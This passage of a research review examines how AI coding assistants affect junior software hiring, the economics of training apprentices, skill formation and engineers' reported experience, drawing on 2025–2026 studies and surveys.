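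According to the May 2026 revision of the study, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023. Senior employment kept growing as before. Slower hiring again caused the junior decline, while junior staff at adopters became less likely to leave. These figures cover all occupations, not just software engineers. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior posts, but not in those for senior posts.

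Selection is a more serious problem here, because firms choose when to advertise for an AI specialist. Three findings from Hosseini and Lichtinger ease this concern. Junior employment at adopters and other firms followed similar paths from 2015 to 2022. The decline in junior employment also appears when they measure from the date of each firm's first such advertisement, reaching 8% after eight quarters. They found no sign that junior employment at adopters was more sensitive to interest rates.

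They also compared junior and senior staff within the same firm and quarter, which controls for anything that affects the whole firm equally. But a hiring freeze would still skew the comparison because it shrinks the junior group faster, as with the age groups in ADP's data.

The timing is also odd, because the decline began in early 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have replaced much junior work with AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, though they can't test this with their data. The end of the hiring boom could also explain an early decline, especially at firms that invest heavily in new technology.

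### No effect in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no effect on hiring when workplaces adopted AI chatbots. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of everyone's jobs, hours and pay. The survey covered 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. A workplace counted as an adopter if its workers reported that the employer encouraged them to use chatbots, as about 43% did.

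Two years after ChatGPT's launch, adopters had not changed their total hours, hiring or separations relative to other workplaces. The estimates rule out a change of more than 2% in hours, or of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of jobs held by people early in their careers. That share was about 8%, so adoption can't have removed more than about 4% of those jobs.

Early-career employment fell in several of these occupations in Denmark, including software development, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the early-career share fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption can explain at most 0.14 points of that decline (0.43 × 0.33), or less than a quarter.

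The study's first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), also found minimal economic effects. The March 2026 revision puts more emphasis on changes within jobs. Among chatbot users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking AI's output or fitting AI tools into the team's work. Employers may have used the saved time for this other work instead of cutting staff.

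### Why the three studies differ

| Study | What counts as adoption | Comparison | Data end | Result for junior staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | The firm buys Copilot | Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | June 2025 | Hiring of junior software engineers about 40% lower |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | The firm advertises for someone to introduce generative AI | Adopters and other firms | Early 2025 | Junior employment about 9% lower after six quarters |
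| Humlum and Vestergaard | The employer encourages staff to use chatbots | Adopters and other workplaces | December 2024 | No detectable change in the early-career share of jobs |

The two American results are closer than they look, because one measures hiring and the other employment, and a large fall in hiring can go with a much smaller fall in employment. For example, if a firm with 100 junior engineers normally hires ten and loses ten each quarter, a 40% cut in hiring leaves it with 96 after one quarter and 92 after two.

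The Danish result and the Copilot study also conflict less than they seem to. Sixteen fewer technical hires a quarter matters a lot to people who want those jobs, but it is only 0.2% of the workforce at a firm with 8,000 employees. An effect of that size could easily go undetected in a study that pools 11 occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect for software developers alone either, but their estimates for single occupations are much less precise and can't rule out a sizeable fall in junior hiring.

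Encouraging people to use chatbots is also a weaker form of adoption than buying a coding tool for most technical staff. Even at Danish workplaces with no AI policy, tools or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work, so the comparison was partly between workplaces that used AI more and those that used it less.

For software engineers, the Copilot study deserves the most weight because it measures actual purchases of a coding tool and deals best with the selection problem. It is good evidence that coding assistants shifted hiring away from junior engineers in coding-heavy jobs, but much weaker evidence of exactly how large the shift was.

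All three studies could miss the effect of managers everywhere deciding not to recruit graduates because they expect AI to do the work. Hiring would then fall at firms with and without AI tools, so comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal the decline. The fall in early-career software jobs across Danish workplaces could reflect this, but it could equally reflect the end of the hiring boom. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt there were large indirect effects, partly because 99.5% of the workers who didn't use chatbots reported no effect on their earnings. But their survey covered only people with jobs, so it couldn't include graduates who hadn't been hired.

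## How will beginners become experienced engineers?

Most experienced engineers learned their trade in a junior job, so firms that hire fewer juniors now will have fewer experienced people to promote later. In this section, "junior" means someone in, or about to start, their first engineering job.

### How juniors pay for their training

A new graduate usually starts with simple work, such as fixing small bugs or adding a field to a form. An experienced colleague reviews each change and explains any mistakes. The employer gets some useful work and hopes to earn back the cost of teaching once the engineer can do harder work.

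An employer that trains a beginner risks losing the engineer before recovering the cost. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano cites Gary Becker's argument that firms won't pay to teach general skills, because a rival can hire the worker afterwards. Employers address this by having beginners do useful work while they learn, which covers most of the cost of training before they leave.

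Suppose a firm trains a junior engineer for two years, then employs them for two more at $150,000 a year, the salary other firms would pay. The engineer is worth $180,000 a year to this firm because of firm-specific skill, meaning knowledge of its systems. Then coding agents become available that can do the junior's simple work for $20,000 a year.

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the junior's work, per year | $100,000 | $20,000 |
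| Junior's salary, per year | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Experienced colleagues' time, per year | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Result of two years' training | −$40,000 | −$200,000 |
| Gain in the next two years | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | −$140,000 |

The firm stops hiring juniors, and so does every other firm that makes the same calculation. Some years later, experienced engineers are scarce and their market pay has risen to $200,000. Training still loses money. Even if a trained engineer is now worth $230,000 a year to the firm, it has to match the market rate, so it still keeps only $30,000 a year and the engineer gets the rest of the benefit.

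Graduates therefore have a better reason than firms to pay for the training. But for the firm to break even, a junior would have to give up $70,000 of the $80,000 salary in each of the two years, leaving $10,000 a year, which is below the US minimum wage for full-time work. Borrowing to replace the lost pay would also be hard, because a bank can't take an engineer's skills as collateral.

### Who will become the next senior?

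South Korea may be further along this path than the United States. Its leading technology companies have stopped recruiting graduates in cohorts and now hire mainly experienced people as posts open. IT job postings fell 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for beginners. About 52% of Korean workers use AI for work, almost double the American share. Firms also find it hard to dismiss staff, so a fall in demand mainly hurts newcomers.

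In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) report these figures and their March 2026 interviews with 14 people from their own networks. Six were engineers with at least six years' experience, and eight were computing or electrical engineering students and recent graduates who had not yet started work.

In the main pattern, which Yu and Moon call "absorption", experienced engineers use AI to do the small jobs they used to hand to juniors. One startup founder had let many juniors go in late 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He asked what a junior could do better than a "100,000-won Claude subscription" (roughly $70). Yet he had learned his own trade by doing that kind of junior work, as a part-time developer who wrote code to order and debugged it every day.

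The students described a similar loss at university. One had wanted to do assignments on his own, but everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect scores, so he started using it too. He earned the same grade in two related courses, but felt he had learned much more in the one he did mostly on his own than in the one he did with AI, where he said he had mainly got better at using ChatGPT.

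Yu and Moon also explain why nobody corrects this. The experienced engineers still expected recruits to arrive with hands-on experience, although some knew that juniors had fewer chances to get it. The students could see the problem but couldn't change how firms hire or how universities grade.

Fourteen interviews can show how absorption happens but not how common it is. Even in this group, an engineer at a large electronics company said that juniors there did much the same work as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect juniors at big firms, but they base this on only a few cases. The founder's experience is also weak evidence that dropping juniors is harmless, since a shortage of experienced staff would take years to appear.

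### When an apprentice is still worth training

The simple example above leaves out that AI can also make a trained engineer more valuable. Garicano and Rayo include both effects in a mathematical model in *Training in the Age of AI*. Their apprentice has no money to pay for training and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so the employer passes on knowledge gradually in return for low-paid work.

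AI increases what an apprentice must know before being useful, but it also lets a fully trained person do more. The effect on training depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained worker divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

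A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained engineer produces X a year, and money loses value at a rate r for each year of waiting. The apprentice works unpaid for T years, but could leave at any time and earn whatever their current knowledge produces. To keep the apprentice, the employer can't teach too much too soon. With t years of training left, the apprentice can know at most enough to produce:

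X × e^(−rt)

Adding up the apprentice's output over T years gives the employer a profit, in today's money, of:

X × T × e^(−rT)

This is highest when T = 1/r, and the apprentice then starts at X/e, or 37% of full output. If AI alone produces less than that, it takes nothing away from the arrangement. If AI produces more, say A, the apprentice has to start at A. The employer has less left to teach, and training shortens to ln(X/A)/r years. With r at 20%, the results look like this:

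| Situation | Trained engineer (X) | AI alone (A) | Ratio | Training | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $180,000 | 0 | – | 5 years | $331,000 |
| AI mostly helps experts | $300,000 | $60,000 | 5 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| AI does more alone | $300,000 | $120,000 | 2.5 | 4.6 years | $550,000 |
| AI does nearly everything | $300,000 | $270,000 | 1.1 | 6 months | $142,000 |

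A ratio just below e therefore isn't disastrous, but training stops being worthwhile as AI approaches the level of a trained engineer. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that to find the ratio, a company would have to compare what its trained people produce using AI with what AI produces alone. There is no good estimate for software engineers. The model also fits law firms and restaurant kitchens better than American software companies, which pay beginners well from the start and so have less room to recover the cost of training them.

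### Learning from worse mentors

Beginners could learn less even if they all still found jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked with. Novices all want to work with the best experts, but they can pay for a place only by working, and wages can't fall below zero.

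If machines take over some beginners' tasks, each top expert needs fewer novices. The other novices move to weaker experts, learn less and later become weaker mentors. Output rises at first because the machines are more productive, but then grows more slowly. In Ide's illustrative example, output jumps by 68%, while growth falls from 30% to 10% a period. After three periods, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the machines.

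These numbers are not a forecast. The result holds only if the automated tasks are ones that novices learn from. If AI saves experts enough time to run more projects, the best experts may take on more novices in total, and growth would speed up instead. Overall welfare falls only if people give enough weight to the future. No one has tracked whether juniors displaced by AI end up with worse mentors, though Ide cites press reports of graduates going to smaller firms.

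There is better evidence that mentors help programmers. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues at a large American company, where younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

### What programmers learn when AI helps

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI gets in the way of learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

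The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers without AI had met more errors and had to fix them alone. They typically ran into three, compared with one in the AI group.

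AI users didn't finish significantly faster on average, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
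| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The table suggests that juniors can use AI and still learn, as long as they try to understand the answer. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener or more skilled to begin with. The groups are also tiny.

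The trial is not proof that AI makes its users slower or dumber, though Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that many people took it that way. The AI group was not slower, and a quiz taken straight after the task measures what people learned about one library, Trio, not whether they became worse programmers. The participants earned a flat fee and had no reason to remember Trio afterwards. Only four had less than four years' experience, so the trial is more about programmers learning a new tool than about beginners learning the job.

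Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant they tested, because agents leave even less for the programmer to do. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their finding that the assistant reduced learning is at least contrary to the commercial interests of their sponsor, Anthropic, which ran the programme behind the work and sells a coding agent.

### Reasons to expect less of a shortage

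AI may replace some of the teaching that juniors lose. A beginner can ask it basic questions at any hour, and repeat them, without taking up a colleague's time. ChatGPT and Claude Code also have learning modes meant to help users understand the work as well as finish it. Ide accepts that AI could spread tacit knowledge by giving novices many examples and immediate guidance.

Juniors with agents can also attempt bigger tasks. Someone who would once have spent the first year on small fixes might now build a whole feature in the first month and learn earlier how its parts fit together. This is the rising ceiling in Garicano and Rayo's model. But somebody has to check the result, and a beginner is poorly placed to do that. An experienced engineer in Yu and Moon's interviews said that AI had made code easy to write but that checking it still took a lot of effort.

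Some employers still hire juniors. The Copilot study found a large drop in junior hiring only in the jobs with the most coding. Ide cites research by Johnston and Makridis in which younger workers gained jobs and pay as AI spread, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect the data were too coarse to show the losses.

Firms may also come to need fewer experienced engineers. A firm that trains a junior today will see the benefit in perhaps five to ten years, and agents have improved so fast that they may be doing much of an experienced engineer's work by then. In that case, firms that stopped hiring juniors will have lost little. But if agents still need expert supervision, those firms will be competing for a shrinking number of experienced engineers. No single firm has much reason to train juniors as a precaution, because its rivals could hire them away once they are trained.

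### Fewer students are choosing computing

Students have already reacted by moving away from computing. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12%, according to Business Standard, citing the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects colleges' enrolment records. Total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Over two years, computing enrolment fell 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students.

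These totals cover students in every year of a course, so they understate the fall in new students. If a four-year course has 1,000 students, 250 in each year, a 12% fall leaves it with 120 fewer. Unless existing students switch subjects, that whole drop comes from the new class, which has 130 students, about half the usual 250. In October 2026, Carleton College in Minnesota had 73 computing majors in their final year and 34 in the year below, according to MarketWatch (2026).

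AI is only one cause of the decline. A Clearinghouse researcher told KQED that AI and a fall in international students both contributed to the previous autumn's drop, and US visa policy has hit master's programmes especially hard. Some interest in computing has also moved to other degree programmes. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes students in other subjects who want to learn some computing, and some of them may become engineers.

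Fewer graduates will mean less competition for junior jobs, but won't produce more experienced engineers. Suppose 1,000 graduates a year used to compete for 800 junior posts. If there are now 880 graduates and 500 posts, the industry trains only 500 people a year. A shortage of graduates would limit the number trained only if hiring recovered. Universities couldn't respond quickly, because a student who starts in 2027 won't graduate until about 2031 or have five years' experience until 2036.

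### Other ways to pay for training

Several proposals would shift more of the cost of training away from employers. Kellogg Insight describes contracts in which trainees agree to work for lower pay for a long period after training. This would stop them from leaving with their new skills, but it would also tie young engineers to one employer in a market where many fear layoffs.

Governments could pay instead. Garicano points to Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. In the example at the start of this section, a 90% refund on the junior's whole salary would be $72,000 a year, just enough to cover the $70,000 annual shortfall. The scheme shows that a government can run such a subsidy, but not that the subsidy would produce good engineers now that engineers use AI. Some of the money would also go to firms that would have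 hired juniors anyway.

Ide suggests subsidies for junior posts with good mentors, residencies like those for new doctors, and taxes or limits on tools that automate beginners' work. A tax would be hard to design for software, because the same coding agent can replace one junior and teach another. Garicano also suggests that competing firms share the cost of training, which would deal with the poaching problem if enough of them joined. In software engineering, all of these are still proposals.

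Certification is another idea. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, compares future engineers to architects, who learn to design buildings without first laying bricks. American architects must earn a degree and pass a six-part exam, and they often need years of documented experience. Architecture firms accept that juniors cost more than they bring in at first. Bellack wants software engineers to train in a similar way, learning to write specifications for agents and check the agents' work.

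A licence would help customers and employers judge who is competent, but it wouldn't pay for anyone's training. It could even make poaching easier by showing rivals whom to hire. Only licensed architects can stamp plans, a legal advantage that most software engineers lack. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve important software, firms would have a stronger reason to train some.

Universities could require students to work without AI in some courses, as Yu and Moon recommend. Enforcing this would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, about a quarter of the people in the no-AI group used AI despite explicit warnings.

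The most practical remedy is already in use at one of the companies in Yu and Moon's interviews. A newcomer first finds a small error in a live product, such as a missing full stop, corrects it, gets the change reviewed and releases it to users. The tasks then get larger, and nobody explains how to solve them. In the end the newcomer has to find a problem as well as fix it. An agent could add the full stop in seconds, so the company is giving up a little efficiency to teach someone how its software gets built. Yu and Moon don't report whether its recruits became better engineers, and the method helps only those who get hired.

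## How do engineers say AI has changed their work?

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked programmers to compare working with and without AI. The programmers reported that with AI they talked to colleagues less, entered deep focus less often and felt less in control of the code. The differences were larger for people with more experience.

### Work with and without AI

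The survey ran from June to September 2026. Mali and colleagues recruited volunteers through an American university's mailing list and online programming communities. Of the 48 respondents who had used AI, 33 were software engineers, nine were students and six were researchers or teachers. They rated 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it.

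Ratings differed clearly for 12 of the 26 statements. The table shows some of the largest differences and one activity whose average rating hardly changed.

| Activity or experience | Average with AI | Average without AI | People who rated it lower / the same / higher with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documentation or forums | 2.46 | 4.19 | 34 / 11 / 3 |
| Entering a state of deep focus | 3.02 | 4.25 | 26 / 18 / 4 |
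| Having control over the code's design | 3.38 | 4.54 | 30 / 15 / 3 |
| Talking through technical problems with peers | 3.06 | 4.00 | 26 / 19 / 3 |
| Losing track of what code is supposed to do | 3.73 | 2.85 | 5 / 16 / 27 |
| Reviewing other developers' code | 3.25 | 3.92 | 18 / 30 / 0 |
| Switching between tasks | 3.96 | 3.40 | 5 / 25 / 18 |
| Writing large blocks of original code | 3.52 | 3.44 | 16 / 12 / 20 |

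A lower rating isn't always a loss, since few engineers will miss searching forums for an error message. A drop in deep focus is more likely to be one, because many programmers enjoy it. Mali and colleagues cite an older survey of 684 open-source developers in which about 73% said they often or always lost track of time while programming. They suggest that focus suffers because an agent may work alone for minutes or hours, so the engineer starts something else and has to switch back later. This explanation fits the rise in task switching, but they didn't test it.

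Engineers still go to colleagues for answers, even if they talk to them less. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 72% of respondents named the people they work with as a place to find specific answers, a larger share than named the code or its documentation.

Company records give some support to the reported fall in code review, because human review also became less common at the company that He and colleagues studied.

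The average rating for original code hardly changed with AI, because higher ratings from 20 people roughly offset lower ones from 16. This result is harder to interpret because some people may have counted an agent's code as their own and others only what they typed.

The survey didn't define "programming with AI", so someone who occasionally accepts a suggested line answered the same question as someone who supervises several agents. People also rated work without AI partly from memory, which may have made it look better than it was. With only 48 volunteers, the direction of the large differences is more reliable than their size. When Mali and colleagues analyzed only the 33 engineers, eight of the 12 differences remained statistically significant.

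### Which groups notice the biggest change?

Mali and colleagues averaged all 26 ratings, after reversing the scores for the five statements about bad experiences. Among the 34 people with at least five years of programming experience, the average fell from 3.84 without AI to 3.20 with it. Among the 14 with less experience, it fell only from 3.56 to 3.46, a drop that could be due to chance.

The less experienced people had little basis for comparison, because 12 of the 14 had programmed without AI for two years or less. More than half were students. The average also counts searching fewer forums as a fall, so it doesn't measure happiness. The result therefore shows that experienced programmers notice a bigger change, but is weaker evidence of how much they mind it. About half of the gap between the groups came from experienced people rating work without AI higher, which could reflect skill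 or nostalgia.

Nine other people in the survey had never programmed with AI, and they expected it to be much worse than users reported. They thought they would write far less original code and fix far fewer bugs with AI, while users reported almost no change in either. Some of the nine may have avoided AI because they already disliked the idea of using it.

People learning to code were less favourable to AI tools than professionals in Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), at 53% compared with 61%. A year earlier, 72% of student respondents had been favourable, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026).

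Experience may affect the role developers see AI playing more than it affects whether they like it. Mali and colleagues cite a survey of 3,380 developers in which less experienced developers mainly saw AI as a teacher, while more experienced developers were more likely to see it as a junior colleague or content generator.

### From writing code to directing and checking it

Suppose an engineer has to add a feature that lets shop managers download their sales figures as a spreadsheet. Without AI, the engineer reads the existing code, writes a function, runs it and fixes what breaks. With a coding agent, the engineer describes what the spreadsheet should contain and gets back changes to six files. The engineer has to check whether the totals are right, whether one manager can see another's sales, and whether all the changes were necessary.

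Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025 for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*. The first survey had 158 participants, 41% of them in New Zealand, and 95 of them also completed the second. In April 2025, 82% of respondents felt they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and 2% felt they spent more.

Engineers rated the time they spent on each task from 1 (much less with AI) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning no change. Between the two surveys, the average for designing, writing and reorganising code fell from 2.51 to 2.40, while the average for reviewing, testing and debugging rose from 2.77 to 2.92. Vella and Blincoe describe this as a shift from creation to verification, and the change in the balance between the two was statistically significant. Both averages were still below 3 in the second survey, so engineers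 felt on average that AI had reduced the time they spent on both kinds of work, but had reduced it less for verification. Of the six tasks, only reviewing code averaged above 3.

Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the saved time goes into what they call supervisory engineering work, which means directing AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes. The list of tasks didn't include instructing AI, so they inferred this partly from engineers' written comments. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a field study, where the mental effort went into comparing several plausible options and discarding most of them.

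The tools changed a great deal between Vella and Blincoe's two surveys and the publication of the results in May 2026. Copilot and ChatGPT were the most common tools in both surveys, and Claude Code was only about two months old at the time of the second. Stack Overflow found that 31% of its respondents used agents in 2025, and 59% did in a smaller survey in April 2026. The shift towards supervision has probably gone further since Vella and Blincoe's surveys.

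### A different idea of the job

An engineer who spends the day checking code may start to wonder what kind of worker they are. In *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals*, Melegati (2026) approaches this question with two ideas from research on organisations. A work identity is what people's work means for their sense of who they are. Identity work is the effort people put into forming, repairing, revising or rejecting that identity, and it often begins when their work stops matching their identity.

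The engineer with the sales spreadsheet has always thought of programming as building things. That engineer could decide that the real skill was always in the design and that typing was incidental, keep writing the hardest parts by hand, or accept that the job is now mostly testing. Accepting this may feel like a demotion, because many developers look down on testing. Melegati cites a survey of 220 software professionals in four countries in which people described testers as "second-class" and rarely involved in decisions.

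Melegati proposes research on this question and has no new data, but he describes interviews in which Schmitt and colleagues saw engineers reconsidering their professional identity. They interviewed 11 engineers at one large company. Junior engineers felt that AI threatened their ownership of the work, while senior engineers worried about their responsibility for the code and control over it.

Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company with 1,200 employees, about a year after it began promoting AI. Ten were software engineers, and the others included testers, architects and managers. They described five kinds of psychological cost:

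- anxiety about being accountable for AI's work
- disruption to their identity as skilled makers
- less meaning and satisfaction
- more mental effort and a heavier workload
- distress about an uncertain future

In response, some people set aside time to keep up their own skills or redefined their role, and others put up with the change. Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI itself, and even people who used it heavily reported these drawbacks. Nearly all the participants had at least ten years' experience, so the interviews show little about engineers who learned the job with AI.

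Many technology workers feel that AI has made them better at their work. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) asked engineers, designers, researchers and other technology workers how AI had changed the way they saw themselves professionally. About 49% felt "amplified", able to do more and do it better. Another 27% felt that AI had redefined their role in a way that was neither clearly good nor bad. About 14% felt less sure of where they stood, and 5% felt less valuable.

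A large group of respondents is satisfied, a sizeable group is neutral and about a fifth are unhappy. That seems a less even division than the two-way split Segal and Rachitsky conclude is under way in the workforce. Most respondents also had mixed feelings, with 77% choosing at least one positive and one negative emotion about AI. People who felt amplified were far more optimistic about their careers than people who felt diminished. AI may have caused that difference, but people whose careers are going well for other reasons may also be more likely to feel amplified.

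### Speed, less drudgery and a wider range

The most common benefit engineers report is speed. Mali and colleagues report that in both of Vella and Blincoe's surveys, 84% said AI had improved their productivity. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, 82% said AI was making them measurably more productive. But people can be wrong about this. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

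AI also takes over dull work. One engineer told Vella and Blincoe, "I spend less time writing repetitive and boilerplate code". Boilerplate is necessary, standard code that takes little thought to write. In a survey of 481 programmers cited by Mali and colleagues, respondents most wanted to hand over the tasks they enjoyed least, such as writing tests and documentation, and were least willing to hand over new features, which they enjoyed most. AI may therefore improve the job for engineers who can choose what to give it, but those whose employers want agents to build the features may lose the work they enjoy most.

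Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe earlier research on customer service staff who became less satisfied when AI took over their easy requests, because those requests had given them a break between difficult ones. Engineers who hand over all their small fixes to AI could have the same problem, though nobody seems to have tested this.

AI can help engineers work in areas they don't know well. An engineer in Vella and Blincoe's study found it useful for unfamiliar programming languages. It was often wrong, but "a wrong-but-close answer" showed the engineer what to search for next. Others pasted in an error message and got an explanation of the likely cause. Engineers also rated their feedback loops (how quickly they find out whether something works) significantly better in the second survey than in the first.

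Stack Overflow's 2025 survey asked people who used agents what they had gained:

| Statement about AI agents | Agree |
|---|---|
| They reduced the time I spend on specific tasks | 70% |
| They increased my productivity | 69% |
| They helped me automate repetitive tasks | 64% |
| They sped up my learning about new technologies or code | 63% |
| They helped me solve complex problems more effectively | 49% |
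| They improved the quality of my code | 38% |
| They improved collaboration within my team | 17% |

Most of these gains are individual. About 42% disagreed that agents had improved collaboration, which is consistent with the drop in conversations that Mali and colleagues found. The learning result is self-reported. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who used AI scored lower on a test afterwards.

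In the same survey, 66% of respondents were frustrated by AI answers that were almost right, and 45% by the time it took to debug AI's code. A fifth had become less confident in their own ability to solve problems.

### Faster work and more tired workers

*At What Cost?* (Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could harm developers' well-being even when it makes them more productive. Checking AI's output takes effort that the usual productivity measures don't count. Managers see how fast AI writes code and expect features sooner, so the time engineers save may turn into extra work. Engineers also ask AI for help instead of their colleagues, which makes the work "faster, but lonelier".

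This position paper has no data of its own on well-being, but some of its predictions match what workers report. In Segal and Rachitsky's survey, the share of respondents with significant burnout rose from 44.7% in 2025 to 55.7% in 2026. About 51% worried about having to do more for the same pay, and 46% about getting trapped in an unsustainable pace. But AI is unlikely to be the only cause of burnout. Manager quality was its strongest driver in the survey, and four in ten respondents feared losing their jobs.

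In early 2024, Ghosh and colleagues asked 24 people, eight of them in IT, to imagine their future jobs with AI. The IT workers expected to be happier with their working hours but less happy with their social image, because they thought other people would wrongly assume that AI did most of their work.

The evidence that coding itself has become more tiring is weaker. According to Mali and colleagues, the share of engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study who said AI made their mental effort, feedback or concentration worse rose from 14% to 27% in six months. Vella and Blincoe call higher productivity alongside worsening experience a paradox. But average ratings for mental effort and concentration didn't change significantly, and most engineers reported no harm on any of the three measures.

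Mali and colleagues also found almost no difference in how much people rushed to meet deadlines with and without AI. This may not count against Guizani and colleagues' argument, because the comparison could miss the problem. If a manager sets tighter deadlines because the team has agents, an engineer will have to rush whether or not they use an agent that afternoon.

### The tool or the employer?

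An engineer who seems to dislike working with AI may actually dislike how the employer introduced it. The company in He and colleagues' study ordered its engineers to double their pull requests. An engineer there who lost the ability to concentrate might have been reacting to Claude Code, that target, or both.

The Danish company that Alami and colleagues studied didn't require anyone to use AI, but people still felt pressure to use it. The company appointed "AI ambassadors", talked about AI constantly in meetings, and asked people to rate their own use on a scale from 1 (novice) to 5 (advanced use of agents). Managers wanted people to reach the upper levels. Alami and colleagues concluded that this pressure and unclear rules about what people could do with AI both made the psychological burden worse. One engineer who had experimented where the rules were unclear said, "I am very hesitant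 at sharing this".

Restrictions on AI tools also caused frustration. Some of the company's customers banned AI services that run on outside servers. One lead engineer could use only a model on the company's own machines, which lacked the computing power to make it useful.

Interviews at one company can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the pressure. That would require comparing engineers who have the same tools but different targets. How the company recruited people may also have affected their answers, because volunteers had to contact the director of its AI programme, who knew who was taking part and was interviewed herself. The researchers promised anonymity, but an engineer with strong complaints might still have stayed away.

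There is little evidence of how many engineers resent being made to use AI. Huxiu's *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026) summarizes, in Chinese, Segal and Rachitsky's survey of about 6,000 people, 12% of whom were in a group that resented being forced to use AI and feared being left behind.

### Attitudes from 2024 to 2026

Stack Overflow's yearly survey gives the longest view of how attitudes have changed. The share of respondents favourable to AI tools fell from 72.0% in 2024 to 59.7% in 2025, while the unfavourable share rose from 6.4% to 20.4%. Attitudes then levelled off, with 62.0% favourable and 21.5% unfavourable in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

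The totals for 2025 and 2026 are similar, but strong support grew:

| Attitude to AI tools | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very favourable | 22.9% | 31.6% |
| Favourable ("somewhat favourable" in 2026) | 36.8% | 30.4% |
| Indifferent ("neutral" in 2026) | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Unfavourable ("somewhat unfavourable" in 2026) | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Very unfavourable | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| Unsure | 2.3% | 1.2% |

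Part of the increase could come from the new wording. Someone who would have chosen "favourable" in 2025 may have found "somewhat favourable" too weak in 2026 and picked "very favourable". But the same change should also have pushed critics towards "very unfavourable", and that share fell, so some of the growth in enthusiasm is probably real.

Trust in AI did not rise as much as Stack Overflow's figures suggest, because the survey's answer options changed. The reported share of respondents with some trust in AI's output rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. In 2025, respondents chose between degrees of trust and distrust. In 2026, most of the options described trust under certain conditions, and the 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. Only 23% trusted it for many tasks, and 7% for many tasks including important decisions.

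The survey also reaches different people each year, so it can't show whether individual engineers changed their minds. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, notes that the company recruits mainly through its own channels, which favours its most active users. That group may be changing as programmers ask AI their questions instead. Responses fell from over 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. Daily AI users were more positive than respondents overall (71% compared with 62%), but people who like AI are also more likely to use it every day.

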